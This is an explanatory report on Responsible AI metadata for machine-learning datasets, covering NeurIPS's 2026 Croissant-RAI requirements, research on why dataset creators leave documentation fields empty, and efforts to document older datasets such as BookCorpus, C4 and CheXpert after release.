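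These answers are encouraging, but they come only from people who chose to respond. The 155 reviewers who responded were less than 6% of the track's 2,680, and the organisers don't report how many authors they invited. Reviewers who ignored the automated reports may well have ignored the survey too.

The 82% also isn't evidence that documentation is easy, because the question was about hosting and hardly anyone had filled in the RAI fields.

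The survey is even less informative about the effect on reviewing. Although 58% of authors agreed that the new requirements had led to fairer or more thorough reviews, NeurIPS had also introduced a new scoring system and a scheme to deal with late or careless reviews that year. An author who got a better review than last time could not tell which change was responsible.

A stricter rule could also put people off submitting. Growth in submissions slowed from 84% in 2024 to 10% in 2025, which the chairs interpret as the track maturing. That is plausible after several years of very fast growth, but the new requirements may have contributed. Bender and Friedman worried that compulsory documentation would exclude researchers from under-represented regions. The chairs' two reports on 2025 don't break down submissions by country, so they don't show whether this happened.

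### The minimal RAI set

The organisers concluded from the empty RAI fields that authors needed clearer instructions, hosting sites should export the fields, and software should check for them at submission. They could improve the instructions and add the checks themselves. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission would now need RAI metadata. They had picked a minimal set of fields with the group that maintains the RAI vocabulary.

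NeurIPS lists eight properties. Five come from the original RAI vocabulary, one is a new yes/no property for synthetic data, and two come from the provenance vocabulary that Croissant 1.1 adopted. The last column of this table shows how often papers already cover the same topics. Its figures come from Arda and colleagues, who had people check 102 dataset papers, chosen with a preference for datasets popular on Hugging Face.

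| Field | What authors must provide | Papers that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| rai:dataLimitations | Known limits and uses to avoid | 95% |
| rai:dataBiases | Known or suspected biases and how they may affect models | 74% |
| rai:personalSensitiveInformation | Sensitive information, such as age, health or religion | 30% |
| rai:dataUseCases | What the data is meant to measure, and evidence that it does | 100% |
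| rai:dataSocialImpact | Possible benefits and harms, and steps to reduce the harms | 66% |
| rai:hasSyntheticData | Whether any of the data is synthetic | Not measured |
| prov:wasDerivedFrom | Links to the source datasets | Not measured |
| prov:wasGeneratedBy | How people or software collected, cleaned and labelled the data | Collection 100%, cleaning 94%, labelling 93% |

Authors who left the limitations field empty in 2025 had probably discussed limitations in their papers anyway. For much of this list, the new rule asks them to copy or condense text they already have. Biases and social impact require more new writing, especially for datasets outside the best-known ones. In a further 500 papers, which a language model labelled without human review, only 49% covered biases and 42% social impact. The licence is short and easy to check, but it can be harder to find in a paper than a discussion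 of limitations. Only 24% of the 102 papers stated it.

The figure for sensitive information may be low because many datasets contain none, rather than because authors are hiding something. NeurIPS sensibly instructs authors to state explicitly when a dataset has none.

The 100% for use cases overstates readiness. Croissant-RAI's definition covers intended and recommended uses, and nearly every paper mentions some. NeurIPS wants evidence that the dataset measures what its authors claim, and a statement of the uses for which nobody has shown this. The creators of a medical knowledge test, for example, might show that practising doctors score well on it and warn that they have not tested whether a high score predicts good advice to patients.

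The minimal set leaves out the separate fields for annotator demographics, the number of labels per item and the maintenance plan. Much of the information about annotators can go under prov:wasGeneratedBy. To help authors complete this field, NeurIPS provides an online editor with space for five activities, such as filtering or annotation, and four people, teams or programs for each. Authors who used crowdworkers are instructed to name the platform and describe how they screened and paid the workers. This at least gives authors a set place to report pay, which the original RAI vocabulary lacked.

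An author uploads a Croissant file to the editor, sees which RAI fields are missing, fills them in and downloads the completed file. NeurIPS has also extended the validator to check for the RAI fields.

### How strictly NeurIPS enforces it

The organisers describe the penalty for missing RAI metadata in several ways. Vanschoren and colleagues warned only that they would flag submissions without it during review. Under the stricter hosting guidelines, missing answers "may constitute grounds for rejection". NeurIPS instructs reviewers to let authors fix unclear answers when they reply to their reviews, but to report serious gaps to the area chair, who oversees a group of papers. Under the same instructions, empty fields or placeholder text can lead to a desk rejection, which is rejection without a full review.

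After the deadline in May 2026, the organisers ran compliance checks and desk-rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid Croissant file. They haven't said how many they rejected, or whether any paper failed because of its RAI fields alone.

The validator and the automated report can check that a field contains text, but NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge whether authors have adequately documented such things as limitations and biases. The track bans reviewers from using language models, so they have to read the text themselves. The ban doesn't cover authors, and a language model can write a plausible paragraph about bias for almost any dataset in seconds. A reviewer who knows the subject might notice that the paragraph is generic, but one who never opens the dataset, like 11% of those surveyed in 2025, probably won't notice if it is wrong.

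Authors are also allowed to use a field to refer readers to a section of the paper if the format makes an answer hard to enter, for instance because it contains equations. A person can follow that reference, but a program comparing limitations across a thousand datasets would find only text such as "see Appendix C" in place of the limitations.

### What the 2026 results could show

Authors received the 2026 decisions on 24 September. The conference is scheduled for 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). The organisers published the previous year's compliance figures on 5 December, so the 2026 figures may follow soon.

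The figures under the new rule should be more informative than those for 2025. The hosting sites still fill in only the core fields, so authors must now complete the RAI fields themselves. If most did, the rule and the editor must be a large part of the reason. The share of initial submissions with missing or placeholder answers would be the most useful measure. Nearly every accepted paper should have complete fields because the organisers can reject the others, so a figure of 99% for accepted papers would mainly show that they enforced their rule.

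Even good figures would lack a control group, because NeurIPS applied the rule to every dataset submission at once. At the same time, it renamed the track from Datasets and Benchmarks to Evaluations and Datasets, widened its scope to studies of how people evaluate AI, and made double-blind review, which hides authors' identities from reviewers, the default. Researchers who submitted in 2026 may therefore differ from those who submitted in 2025 in how carefully they document data. A similar conference that still left the RAI fields optional would make a useful comparison.

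Anonymity also affects the metadata, because authors have to keep identifying details out of the Croissant file even though Croissant requires a creator. NeurIPS presents its list of required core fields as the standard Croissant requirements, but the list leaves out the creator, the description and the publication date. Unless somebody restores the creator's name after acceptance, the final file will be less complete than an ordinary one.

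The evidence so far suggests that authors usually fill in a field when a conference requires it and software automates most of the work, and usually leave it blank when neither is true. A requirement alone would probably get some text into the RAI fields, because few authors would risk a rejection over eight answers. It is much less certain that the text would help anyone choose a dataset.

### Datasets the rule doesn't reach

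The rule applies to newly submitted datasets, so it does almost nothing for datasets already in use. A team that tests models on existing public data doesn't need to provide Croissant files for that data, according to NeurIPS (2026), as long as the data isn't part of the paper's contribution. The call for papers is stricter about benchmarks that collect "new or existing datasets", because the underlying datasets must follow the same guidelines, including the one on Croissant files. Someone building a benchmark from ten datasets released in 2015 could reasonably be unsure whether to document them.

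If the team substantially processes the old data, the new version does need a Croissant file with links to the sources. According to the editor's instructions, biases and licence conditions carry over from a source dataset, so the team has a reason to look into them. But the documentation of the original datasets stays as it was.

The new metadata may also not reach people who use the datasets. NeurIPS tells authors to download the Croissant file from the hosting site, add the RAI fields and upload the result to OpenReview, the peer-review site. The six steps in its instructions don't include putting the completed file back with the data, so someone who later downloads the Croissant file that Hugging Face generates would get a version without RAI fields.

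The conference also receives only a small share of the datasets that people publish. Even if all 1,995 submissions in 2025 had each included a new, perfectly documented dataset, the total would have been about 6% of the number that Hugging Face users uploaded in a single month.

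## Why people leave fields empty

The NeurIPS figures show that authors skipped the RAI fields when they could, but neither the figures nor the conference's author survey shows why. Interviews and user studies suggest that people get little in return for writing documentation and often don't have the information they need for it. Confusing field names seem to be a fairly small part of the problem.

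### A trial of the Croissant fields

In April 2024, Akhtar and colleagues began a five-week test of whether people could fill in Croissant metadata and would agree on the answers. They recruited nine volunteers from the community that develops Croissant and chose ten popular datasets of text, images and speech, including COCO. Three volunteers described each dataset, producing 30 descriptions. The template had ten core fields and six responsible-AI (RAI) fields, and the volunteers could consult the data, its paper and its dataset card.

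About 83% of the volunteers' responses rated Croissant's field names as intuitive, and about 90% rated its specification as understandable. In 25 of the 30 responses, the volunteers thought the format covered the important information about the dataset. Newcomers would probably give lower ratings, since these volunteers were already somewhat familiar with the format.

Their answers matched less well than the ratings might suggest. The study measured agreement with BLEU, a score based on shared four-word sequences, where 1 means that two texts are identical. The average was 0.55 for the core fields and 0.41 for the RAI fields, but individual fields varied a lot:

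| Field | Group | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Core | 0.74 |
| Language | Core | 0.73 |
| Creator | Core | 0.63 |
| Dates of collection | RAI | 0.63 |
| Citation | Core | 0.62 |
| Web address | Core | 0.59 |
| Description | Core | 0.52 |
| Collection process | RAI | 0.41 |
| Use cases | RAI | 0.40 |
| Sensitive information | RAI | 0.38 |
| Annotation platform | RAI | 0.32 |
| Publication date | Core | 0.31 |
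| Annotator demographics | RAI | 0.29 |
| Publisher | Core | 0.26 |

BLEU is a crude measure for this purpose. "Amazon Mechanical Turk" and "MTurk crowdworkers" refer to the same platform but share no words. Some of the gap between the two groups therefore reflects the longer, freer answers people give in RAI fields.

Core fields aren't always easier to understand than RAI fields. The lowest score was for publisher, a core field that the volunteers often confused with creator, although schema.org has had both properties for years. If a university laboratory makes a dataset and puts it on Hugging Face, the publisher could reasonably be the laboratory, the university or Hugging Face.

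The volunteers understood the questions, but in seven of the 30 responses they complained that some fields were redundant or impossible to fill in. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to responsible-AI fields such as annotator demographics and sensitive information, for which the datasets' documentation either lacked the answers or made them hard to find. This happened even though every dataset had a paper and a dataset card, and the study used only fields that an outsider could be expected to look up, so it left out biases, limitations and social impact.

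They were also describing other people's datasets. A dataset's creator should know who labelled it, so the trial is better evidence about retrofitting than about why creators leave their own fields blank.

### Writers do the work and readers benefit

The best evidence about creators comes from research on datasheets and similar documents, most of it done inside companies and much of it older than Croissant. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people at one large technology company. They then asked each person to answer the full list of datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again.

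The participants thought documentation was useful, for instance for finding datasets and getting new colleagues started, but their own was patchy. They concentrated on whether the company had approved a dataset for use and gave less thought to whether anyone should use it or what might go wrong. They also had trouble working out what a stranger would need to know.

People probably leave fields empty because filling them in mostly helps somebody else. A dataset's creator already knows how they collected the data. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners and often heard this complaint. A participant who led documentation work at a large company described the attitude of colleagues who had the information in their heads as "why do I have to take the time to write it?" A startup founder called documentation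 a "luxury". Organisations tended not to prioritise it unless a regulation or business requirement forced them to.

Chang and Custis recruited only people whose jobs already involved documentation, so practitioners in general are probably less keen on it. The problem also extends beyond a few companies. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in deploying machine learning systems.

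People who write documentation for their own team may need it themselves a year later. One engineer told Chang and Custis that going back to records of earlier work saved the team a lot of time. Someone who uploads a dataset to Hugging Face may never meet the people who download it, so the incentive to fill in RAI fields for a public dataset is probably weaker than the incentive to write internal documentation, which most of these studies examined.

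### Careers reward models over data

The low status of data work was already familiar by 2021, when Sambasivan and colleagues titled their paper on data problems in high-stakes AI *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. Some engineers Chang and Custis interviewed also preferred technical projects to documentation, because documentation counted as non-technical work and didn't affect their performance reviews or promotion.

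Later research suggests that this has only partly changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Startups find it especially hard to spare the time because they are trying to survive.

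The same review found progress on documentation. Studies from 2018 to 2022 often reported no documentation at all. More recent ones describe specialists who produce it routinely, and in some companies good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Practitioners with such targets kept documenting even though it was laborious, which supports the view that incentives were a large part of the problem.

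However, much of this new documentation covers what models produce and how they fail after release. Deng and colleagues observe that responsible-AI tools in general focus on model outputs and neglect earlier stages such as data annotation. A company could document its AI systems much better than in 2020 and still have nothing to enter in Croissant's field for annotator demographics.

### Questions that are hard to interpret or answer

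Participants in Heger and colleagues' study didn't know how much detail to give. Some worked with data that arrived continuously and weren't sure what counted as "the dataset". When they got stuck, they typically didn't ask anyone for help.

They also didn't connect the questions with responsible AI. Someone who has never considered that younger and older raters may judge a joke differently could easily see a question about annotators' ages as pointless paperwork. A policy manager told Chang and Custis that teams had the same trouble with model cards, the equivalent of dataset cards for models.

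The exercise probably made the questions seem harder than they would be in practice, because participants received the whole list in one Word document without the usual guidance on when to answer each question. Heger and colleagues warn against treating the study as an evaluation of datasheets. The format is less likely to explain the confusion about purpose, since other research has found it too. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, and report that practitioners often misunderstand how bias can arise in their work and therefore write that it isn't relevant.

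Other questions are clear, but the person filling in the form doesn't have the answer. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 publications about dataset documentation, which together propose 51 tools, and argues that designers overlook the work of getting the information. Croissant-RAI's labelling fields, for example, assume that an institution systematically records who its annotators are. An engineer who bought labels from an outside company might have to ask the purchasing department for the contract, then ask the supplier for details that it may never have collected. The answer to the datasheet's question about pay may be in personnel records that the engineer can't see.

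Some questions can't be answered from records and require judgment. For example, a form might ask whether the data could offend or threaten people in a culture the engineer doesn't know well. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues point out that most technical staff have no training in ethics and that tool designers seldom discuss this extra work.

Designers could have discovered these problems by consulting future users, but few report doing so. The publications for 30 of the 51 tools don't mention involving stakeholders. Designers involved stakeholders for ten tools and built their input into only two. Some designers may have consulted stakeholders without reporting it.

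This lack of consultation plausibly slows adoption, but the review doesn't establish that it does, because Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues read what designers wrote and didn't compare how many people used each tool. Consultation also isn't enough on its own, since Google developed Data Cards with its own teams and people still took shortcuts.

### Fear of criticism and lawsuits

Dataset creators can avoid making a damaging admission by leaving a field empty. If they write that some people in a dataset's photographs never gave consent, a journalist or an opposing lawyer could quote them. Gebru and colleagues warned about legal exposure when they proposed datasheets, and at least some companies have probably considered it.

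There is little direct evidence for this motive, though. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that practitioners "could plausibly" worry about legal or public relations risks, but this is their conjecture, not a finding from the studies they reviewed. Those studies do report other reasons for keeping quiet about ethical problems. Some practitioners feel unqualified to speculate about everything other people might do with their work, and some worry that a list of known concerns would give readers a false sense of security. Chang and Custis also found that organisations were reluctant to be open because they regarded the workings of their models as trade secrets.

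Interviews may understate the fear of lawsuits, since an employee who knows about a rights problem has good reason not to mention it to a researcher. The fear probably also depends on the metadata field. Most papers about popular datasets state some limitations, so academic authors, at least, are willing to admit weaknesses. It is normal for a paper to say that a dataset has few photographs from rural areas, but disclosing that nobody checked who owns them could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

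### Tools outside the normal workflow

Heger and colleagues' participants wanted documentation built into the tools they already used and automated as much as possible. People in most studies of the subject ask for this, and some evidence suggests it would improve the documentation as well as save time. In research that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, practitioners who used a separate documentation tool made more errors and noted fewer ethical considerations than those whose documentation was well integrated with their existing tools. This is better evidence than a stated preference because it concerns what people wrote.

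Fields also stay empty because people often fill them in late. People forget details that they don't record during development, and reconstructing them later is slow and prone to error. A hosting site usually generates the Croissant file when somebody uploads the data, which may be a year after the annotators finished work. Researchers use NeurIPS's editor later still, when they are preparing a submission and have a deadline. Under deadline pressure, practitioners leave questions unanswered or reuse text from another system's documentation.

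By comparison, the competition between metadata schemas probably explains little.

### Documents that go out of date

Some creators may hesitate to describe data that will soon change. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to maintain documentation when models change quickly, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for maintaining it.

Automation solves only part of this problem. If the New York weather agency publishes a Croissant file for its daily readings, software can update the row count every night. But if somebody moves a thermometer to a rooftop, the limitations field will be wrong until a person edits it. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that the parts of a document most important for managing risk may also be the most likely to go out of date, because people have to write them by hand.

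This excuse is weaker for a fixed dataset. COCO's 2014 photographs and labels don't change, so a description of how people labelled them should still be correct. Only a few fields, such as the maintenance plan and known problems, would need updating.

### Whether readers act on documentation

Dataset creators would be easier to persuade to fill in the fields if there were good evidence that doing so changes what readers do. The best-known experiment is Boyd's 2021 laboratory study. Machine learning engineers thought aloud while they worked with unfamiliar training data, and only some of them had a datasheet.

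The engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and, by Winecoff and Bogen's account, were more likely to raise concerns without prompting. Engineers without one often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked about them, and both groups struggled to come up with a concrete plan. The datasheet seems to have helped direct people's attention to ethical issues, but it didn't show them how to fix the data or help them decide whether to abandon it.

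People in a study also have more reason to read a document than people at work. Winecoff and Bogen report that many practitioners look only briefly at existing documentation before arranging a meeting or asking a colleague. That works inside a company, but someone who downloads a stranger's dataset usually can't do either, so written answers may matter more for public datasets than these studies suggest.

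Non-technical readers also have difficulty with documentation. In one of the reviewed studies, people without technical backgrounds used it to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion couldn't correctly identify the model's basic purpose. A field that an engineer has filled in carefully may still be of little use to a lawyer or a product designer.

Experiments of this kind are rare. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that most papers proposing documentation tools offer little evidence that the tools achieve their aims. Documentation plausibly has benefits, but nobody can yet tell a busy dataset creator how much harm an hour spent on it is likely to prevent.

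Relying on interviews also makes it hard to rank the causes. People can say that they had no time, but they may not realise that they would have skipped the question even with more time. Lack of incentives has the most support and fear of lawsuits the least. Lack of incentives comes up repeatedly in the studies, and practitioners did more when their employers rewarded the work.

### The box-ticking objection

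If people have so little reason to fill in the fields, an obvious response is to make the fields mandatory. Critics object that people then fill them in without thinking. Deng and colleagues cite practitioners who feared that their companies' responsible-AI processes were becoming "check-the-box" exercises. They also cite several studies in which documentation had been reduced to a compliance task.

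This could leave readers worse off. An empty bias field at least gives no false assurance, whereas a bland paragraph suggests that somebody investigated.

The practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review connected box-ticking with a lack of time and staff, so the form itself may not be to blame. A requirement can help with both, because employees often cite regulations when they ask managers for resources, and managers who would ignore an ethical argument may listen to a legal one.

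Thoughtless answers can be useful when the question is factual. An engineer who copies "five labels per image" from a contract without thinking helps readers as much as a thoughtful one would. Thoughtless answers are much less useful for questions about biases and social impact, where readers need the writer to have considered the data. The risk of getting them is therefore a stronger reason not to require written discussion than not to require facts.

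Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues would go further and move responsibility from individuals to institutions. They want researchers to pause development of new documentation tools and study why organisations don't support the existing ones. A university could, for example, require a project to record annotators' pay and consent in its ethics application, before any labelling starts. The dataset's creator could then copy those answers into the metadata instead of trying to remember them. This seems more promising than adding another form, but it would take university staff time, and their review includes no trial of whether people would fill in more fields as a result.

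## Older datasets documented after release

A university can ask for pay and consent records before its next project starts labelling, but if a dataset came out ten years ago, somebody has to reconstruct its documentation from the files, old papers and the creators' memories. Documentation debt is the work left for later when a dataset is released without adequate documentation. Researchers have done part of this work for several well-known datasets. They usually recovered far more about what the data contains than about how people made it, and the creators' help mattered most on questions such as pay and consent.

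### BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of self-published books, many of them romance and fantasy novels, from the e-book site Smashwords. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected it for a system that matched film dialogue with passages in books. Other developers then used it to train more than 30 influential language models, including Google's BERT. The original paper described the collection in one short paragraph and six summary statistics.

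Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, went through every datasheet question for BookCorpus. The dataset's creators no longer distributed it and instead told visitors to their web page to collect their own books from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent got the files through a security hole in the creators' website, which they reported. For comparison, they used BookCorpusOpen, a replica that another developer made in 2020, and a list of 411,826 books that they scraped from Smashwords in April 2021.

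The files contained 11,038 books, as the original paper had stated, but only 7,185 different ones. The creators had sorted the books into folders by genre, and the same book often appeared in several. Six books appeared five times each. There were also 98 empty files. The creators had given a minimum length of 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, so many of them had probably lost part of their text.

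Romance made up 26.1% of the files in BookCorpus, compared with 18.0% in the replica and 16.0% of books on Smashwords. The BookCorpus percentages count duplicates, so they describe the files a model would be trained on rather than the number of different titles. The comparison is also a little unfair because the creators took only long, free books that were on Smashwords around 2014. Still, the large share of romance matters to anyone using BookCorpus as a sample of ordinary English.

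Bandy and Vincent's most serious finding is that BookCorpus probably violated the copyright restrictions of many books, though they leave the details to copyright experts. The files contain 788 instances of a sentence with instructions for readers who didn't buy the book to go back to Smashwords and get their own copy. They also contain 111 instances of a sentence with the restriction that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes". These are counts of sentences, so they don't give the share of books with such a notice.

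Several answers in the datasheet are "Unknown" because Bandy and Vincent couldn't find out who collected the books, how the creators paid them, when they did the work, or whether anyone kept the uncleaned text. The creators might still remember some of this. The answer on ethical review is "Likely no" because the original paper doesn't mention one, which is weak evidence.

There is also some doubt about which version of BookCorpus the datasheet describes. The creators' website had the text in two forms. The one split into sentences matched the published total of 984,846,357 words exactly, while the one with a file per book was more than 170 million words short. Some of the empty files may be books that the creators later removed. Bandy and Vincent think they had the original or something very close to it, but they couldn't establish whether BERT's developers had trained on the same files.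 Developers can therefore only estimate how many duplicates were in BERT's training data.

### C4, a web corpus with a published recipe

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, had a better starting point because its makers had published the steps for building it. They took the April 2019 snapshot from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies large parts of the web, and applied a series of filters. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes the result as about 750 GB of "reasonably clean and natural English text". But running the scripts that built C4 cost thousands of dollars, so few people could check that description.

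In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) documented the 365 million pages of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) and made a copy available for download. Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and much of their text is probably machine-translated. Some of the older patents had also been converted from scanned pages by software, which adds spelling errors.

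Dodge and colleagues found that C4 also contained between 2% and 25% of the reference answers in each text-generation benchmark they checked, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. A model trained on C4 could score well on those benchmarks partly by repeating text it had seen.

The most useful part of the study examines text excluded from C4. One filter removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without that filter and got about 30 million more pages. When they grouped a sample of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law and same-sex marriage. The filter removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classed as African American English and 6.2% of those it classed as white-aligned English. The model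 was trained on tweets, so its classification of web pages is rough, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Identifying the pages removed from C4 required both the published filter rules and the original web snapshot, because C4 alone doesn't show what was filtered out. It would have been much harder if the makers had kept their filters private or Common Crawl had deleted the snapshot.

Dodge and colleagues had to infer some facts from indirect evidence. They estimated a page's age from the date when the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, first recorded it. That date can be months late, and the archive had only about 65% of the pages. They estimated the writers' countries from the location of the web servers, although a Nigerian site may well use a server in Virginia. They didn't try to identify the writers' ethnicity or gender, which they considered infeasible and ethically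 questionable.

Some later developers did read the documentation. *BloombergGPT* (2023), the paper on Bloomberg's financial language model, mentions the unusual amount of patent text in C4 and cites Dodge and colleagues. Bloomberg still used C4 for about a fifth of the model's training data.

### Medical scans

CheXpert is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with labels for 14 observations, such as fractures and pneumonia. The original paper, *CheXpert* (2019), already named the hospital, gave the dates of the X-rays and explained the choice of labels. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) added a full datasheet. Three of its five authors had helped to make the dataset.

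Much of the datasheet reorganises information from the paper, the website and the code. It also records facts that nobody could learn from the X-rays. The hospital's ethics board approved the work, and its rules and federal guidelines didn't require each patient's consent for the use of de-identified data. The hospital tells all patients that it may share their information with researchers. Nobody on the team received extra pay. BookCorpus's datasheet answers several of the same questions with "Unknown" or "Likely no".

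Even with this help, Garbin and colleagues couldn't say which X-ray machine had produced each image. This matters because a model may perform worse on images from an unfamiliar machine. They did find, with a simple count, that about 15% of the patients account for half the images, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

The datasheet also has at least one questionable answer. It says "No" to whether the dataset contains sensitive data, although the question gives health data as an example and every record pairs an X-ray with medical findings. A catalogue compiled by other researchers, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), cites the datasheet but lists the patients' sex and age as sensitive features. Copying the datasheet's answer into Croissant's field for sensitive information would mislead anyone searching for health data.

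The datasheet's 2021 answer that the raw images and reports would stay private also went out of date. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) released the reports, more patient demographics, and 47 pieces of technical metadata for each image, so outsiders could check facts that only Stanford's staff could check in 2021.

LIDC-IDRI, the collection of chest CT scans annotated by anonymous radiologists, is harder to document. Muthu and Shalen converted 100 of its scans to VIDS, their own standard. Up to four radiologists had outlined each lump, so Muthu and Shalen could calculate how well the outlines agreed. The average overlap score was 0.78, where 1 means identical outlines. But they couldn't recover who drew which outline or when, so for every scan they listed the annotator as "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel" and the date as a range, 2004 to 2010.

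The converted dataset passed all 21 of the standard's checks, and the validator reported "provenance complete". Muthu and Shalen argue that anyone who opens the files will see how little provenance information they contain. A careful reader probably will, but a program that relied on the validator's result would treat the provenance as complete.

### Tracing licences by hand

The other cases each cover one dataset in depth. The Data Provenance Initiative instead asked a few questions about 1,858 text datasets, which developers use to fine-tune language models, meaning to train them further for particular tasks or behaviour. As Longpre and colleagues describe it, annotators traced each licence in five steps:

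1. They gathered every licence statement they could find in the paper, on GitHub and Hugging Face, on the index site Papers with Code, and in any larger collection that included the dataset.
2. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, not to the accompanying code. A label on Hugging Face counted only if the dataset's creator had added it.
3. They recorded the type of licence, or "unspecified" if they found none.
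4. They noted whether the licence allowed commercial use, required credit, or required people to share adapted versions under the same terms. If there were several licences, the strictest applied.
5. They recorded the creators, the original sources and how widely people used the dataset, because some legal teams consider these when a licence is unclear.

Before this work, Hugging Face had no licence for 69% of the datasets, and the other two sites were about the same. Tracing reduced the share to 31%. The table compares the traced licences with the labels on Hugging Face:

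| Traced licence | Labelled commercial | Labelled non-commercial or academic | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 3 | 677 | 856 |
| Non-commercial or academic only | 122 | 93 | 217 | 432 |
| None found | 164 | 11 | 395 | 570 |
| Total | 462 | 107 | 1,289 | 1,858 |

Hugging Face labelled 462 datasets as open to commercial use, but the annotators confirmed this for only 176 and found that the licences of another 122 forbade it. A common mistake was to treat the licence for a project's code as the licence for its data. Longpre and colleagues also report that 27% of Hugging Face's labels were too permissive, but that figure includes the 217 restricted datasets with no label, and it would be fairer to call those entries incomplete.

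Creators had opened 677 datasets to commercial use without this showing on Hugging Face, the largest number in the table apart from the totals. A cautious company would have avoided these datasets needlessly. The search can be useful even when it finds no licence, because a developer then knows that the licence is probably missing at the source as well as on the hosting site.

Some of the categories are debatable. Longpre and colleagues treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. It isn't clear whether those terms bind people who didn't generate the output themselves.

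Volunteers also searched about 500 papers for the original sources of the text. For 7% of the datasets, they could record only an undisclosed set of web pages as the source.

### Which facts can be recovered

These cases suggest that facts about an older dataset fall into four groups: those that can be computed from the files, those stated in a paper or on a web page, those known only to the creators, and those that were never recorded or whose record is lost. The table sorts 19 of the 20 RAI fields by where an outsider would most likely find the answer.

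| Group | RAI fields | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computable from the files | dataCollectionMissingData, annotationsPerItem, dataBiases, personalSensitiveInformation | Software can count gaps and labels, measure some kinds of imbalance and search for details such as email addresses |
| Stated in a paper or web page | dataCollection, dataCollectionType, dataCollectionRawData, dataCollectionTimeframe, dataPreprocessingProtocol, dataAnnotationProtocol, dataAnnotationPlatform, machineAnnotationTools, dataUseCases, dataLimitations | Creators usually describe the purpose and main steps when they present a dataset |
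| Known only to the creators | dataAnnotationAnalysis, dataImputationProtocol, dataManipulationProtocol, dataReleaseMaintenancePlan | Papers often leave out how creators settled disagreements, filled gaps or made late changes, and what they plan to do next |
| Never recorded or lost | annotatorDemographics | Many projects never asked, or removed the details to protect annotators |

The missing field is dataSocialImpact, which requires a judgment that an informed outsider can make at any time. Someone writing about BookCorpus today might judge its social impact better than its creators could have in 2015, because its later uses and the books' authors' reactions are now known.

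The source of the information for a metadata field depends on the dataset. The number of labels per item is easy to compute from LIDC-IDRI, which includes each radiologist's outlines. CheXpert's validation set contains only a final label for each X-ray, so users need the paper to learn that three radiologists voted on it. CheXpert's paper also gives the dates of collection, but for BookCorpus only the creators could supply them.

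Programs can often answer documentation questions only in part. A program can count the 98 empty files in BookCorpus, but it can't determine whether a download failed or somebody deleted the text. Identifying bias also requires a comparison, since the share of romance novels in BookCorpus means little without the share on Smashwords. A program also won't detect a bias that nobody thought to measure.

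The reasons for choices made in building a dataset are harder to recover than the results of those choices. *PRITES* (2025), a framework for assessing existing datasets of scraped web pages, notes that software can often record how a dataset changed but has trouble capturing why somebody made each choice. Hosting sites don't supply the missing reasons. Rondina and colleagues found that the documentation for popular datasets was least complete on collection and processing.

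The third group shrinks as people change jobs, forget or die. Asking the creators is therefore the most urgent part of retrofitting. If somebody preserves the files, they can be examined later with better software.

### Consent and annotator demographics

Consent is difficult to document after release because it depends on what people knew and agreed to when the data was collected. Croissant-RAI has no separate field for consent, so anyone documenting an older dataset also has to decide where to record it.

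The answers differed widely among the three datasets researchers wrote about most. CheXpert's creators could cite a formal waiver. For BookCorpus, Bandy and Vincent answered "No", based on the copyright notices and a newspaper report in which one author said, "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". C4 contains text from hundreds of millions of pages, and the people documenting it often had no information about who wrote them.

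It is still useful to record that nobody asked for consent, and a retrofitter can sometimes establish this with reasonable confidence. The worst case is a dataset, such as a set of recorded interviews, whose creators probably used consent forms that nobody can find. The forms might have allowed any research or only one study, and a retrofitter can't tell which from the recordings.

Asking people for consent now is sometimes possible. For example, many BookCorpus authors included an email address in their books. Their answers would matter for future use but wouldn't show that anyone had agreed in 2014.

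Annotator demographics are difficult to add later because the annotators may be hard to reach. Stanford could probably still ask the eight radiologists who labelled CheXpert's test set for their ages and genders. It would be much harder to reach a thousand crowdworkers who each did an hour's work in 2016. The crowdsourcing platform might have some records, but it may have had no reason to collect relevant details such as native language.

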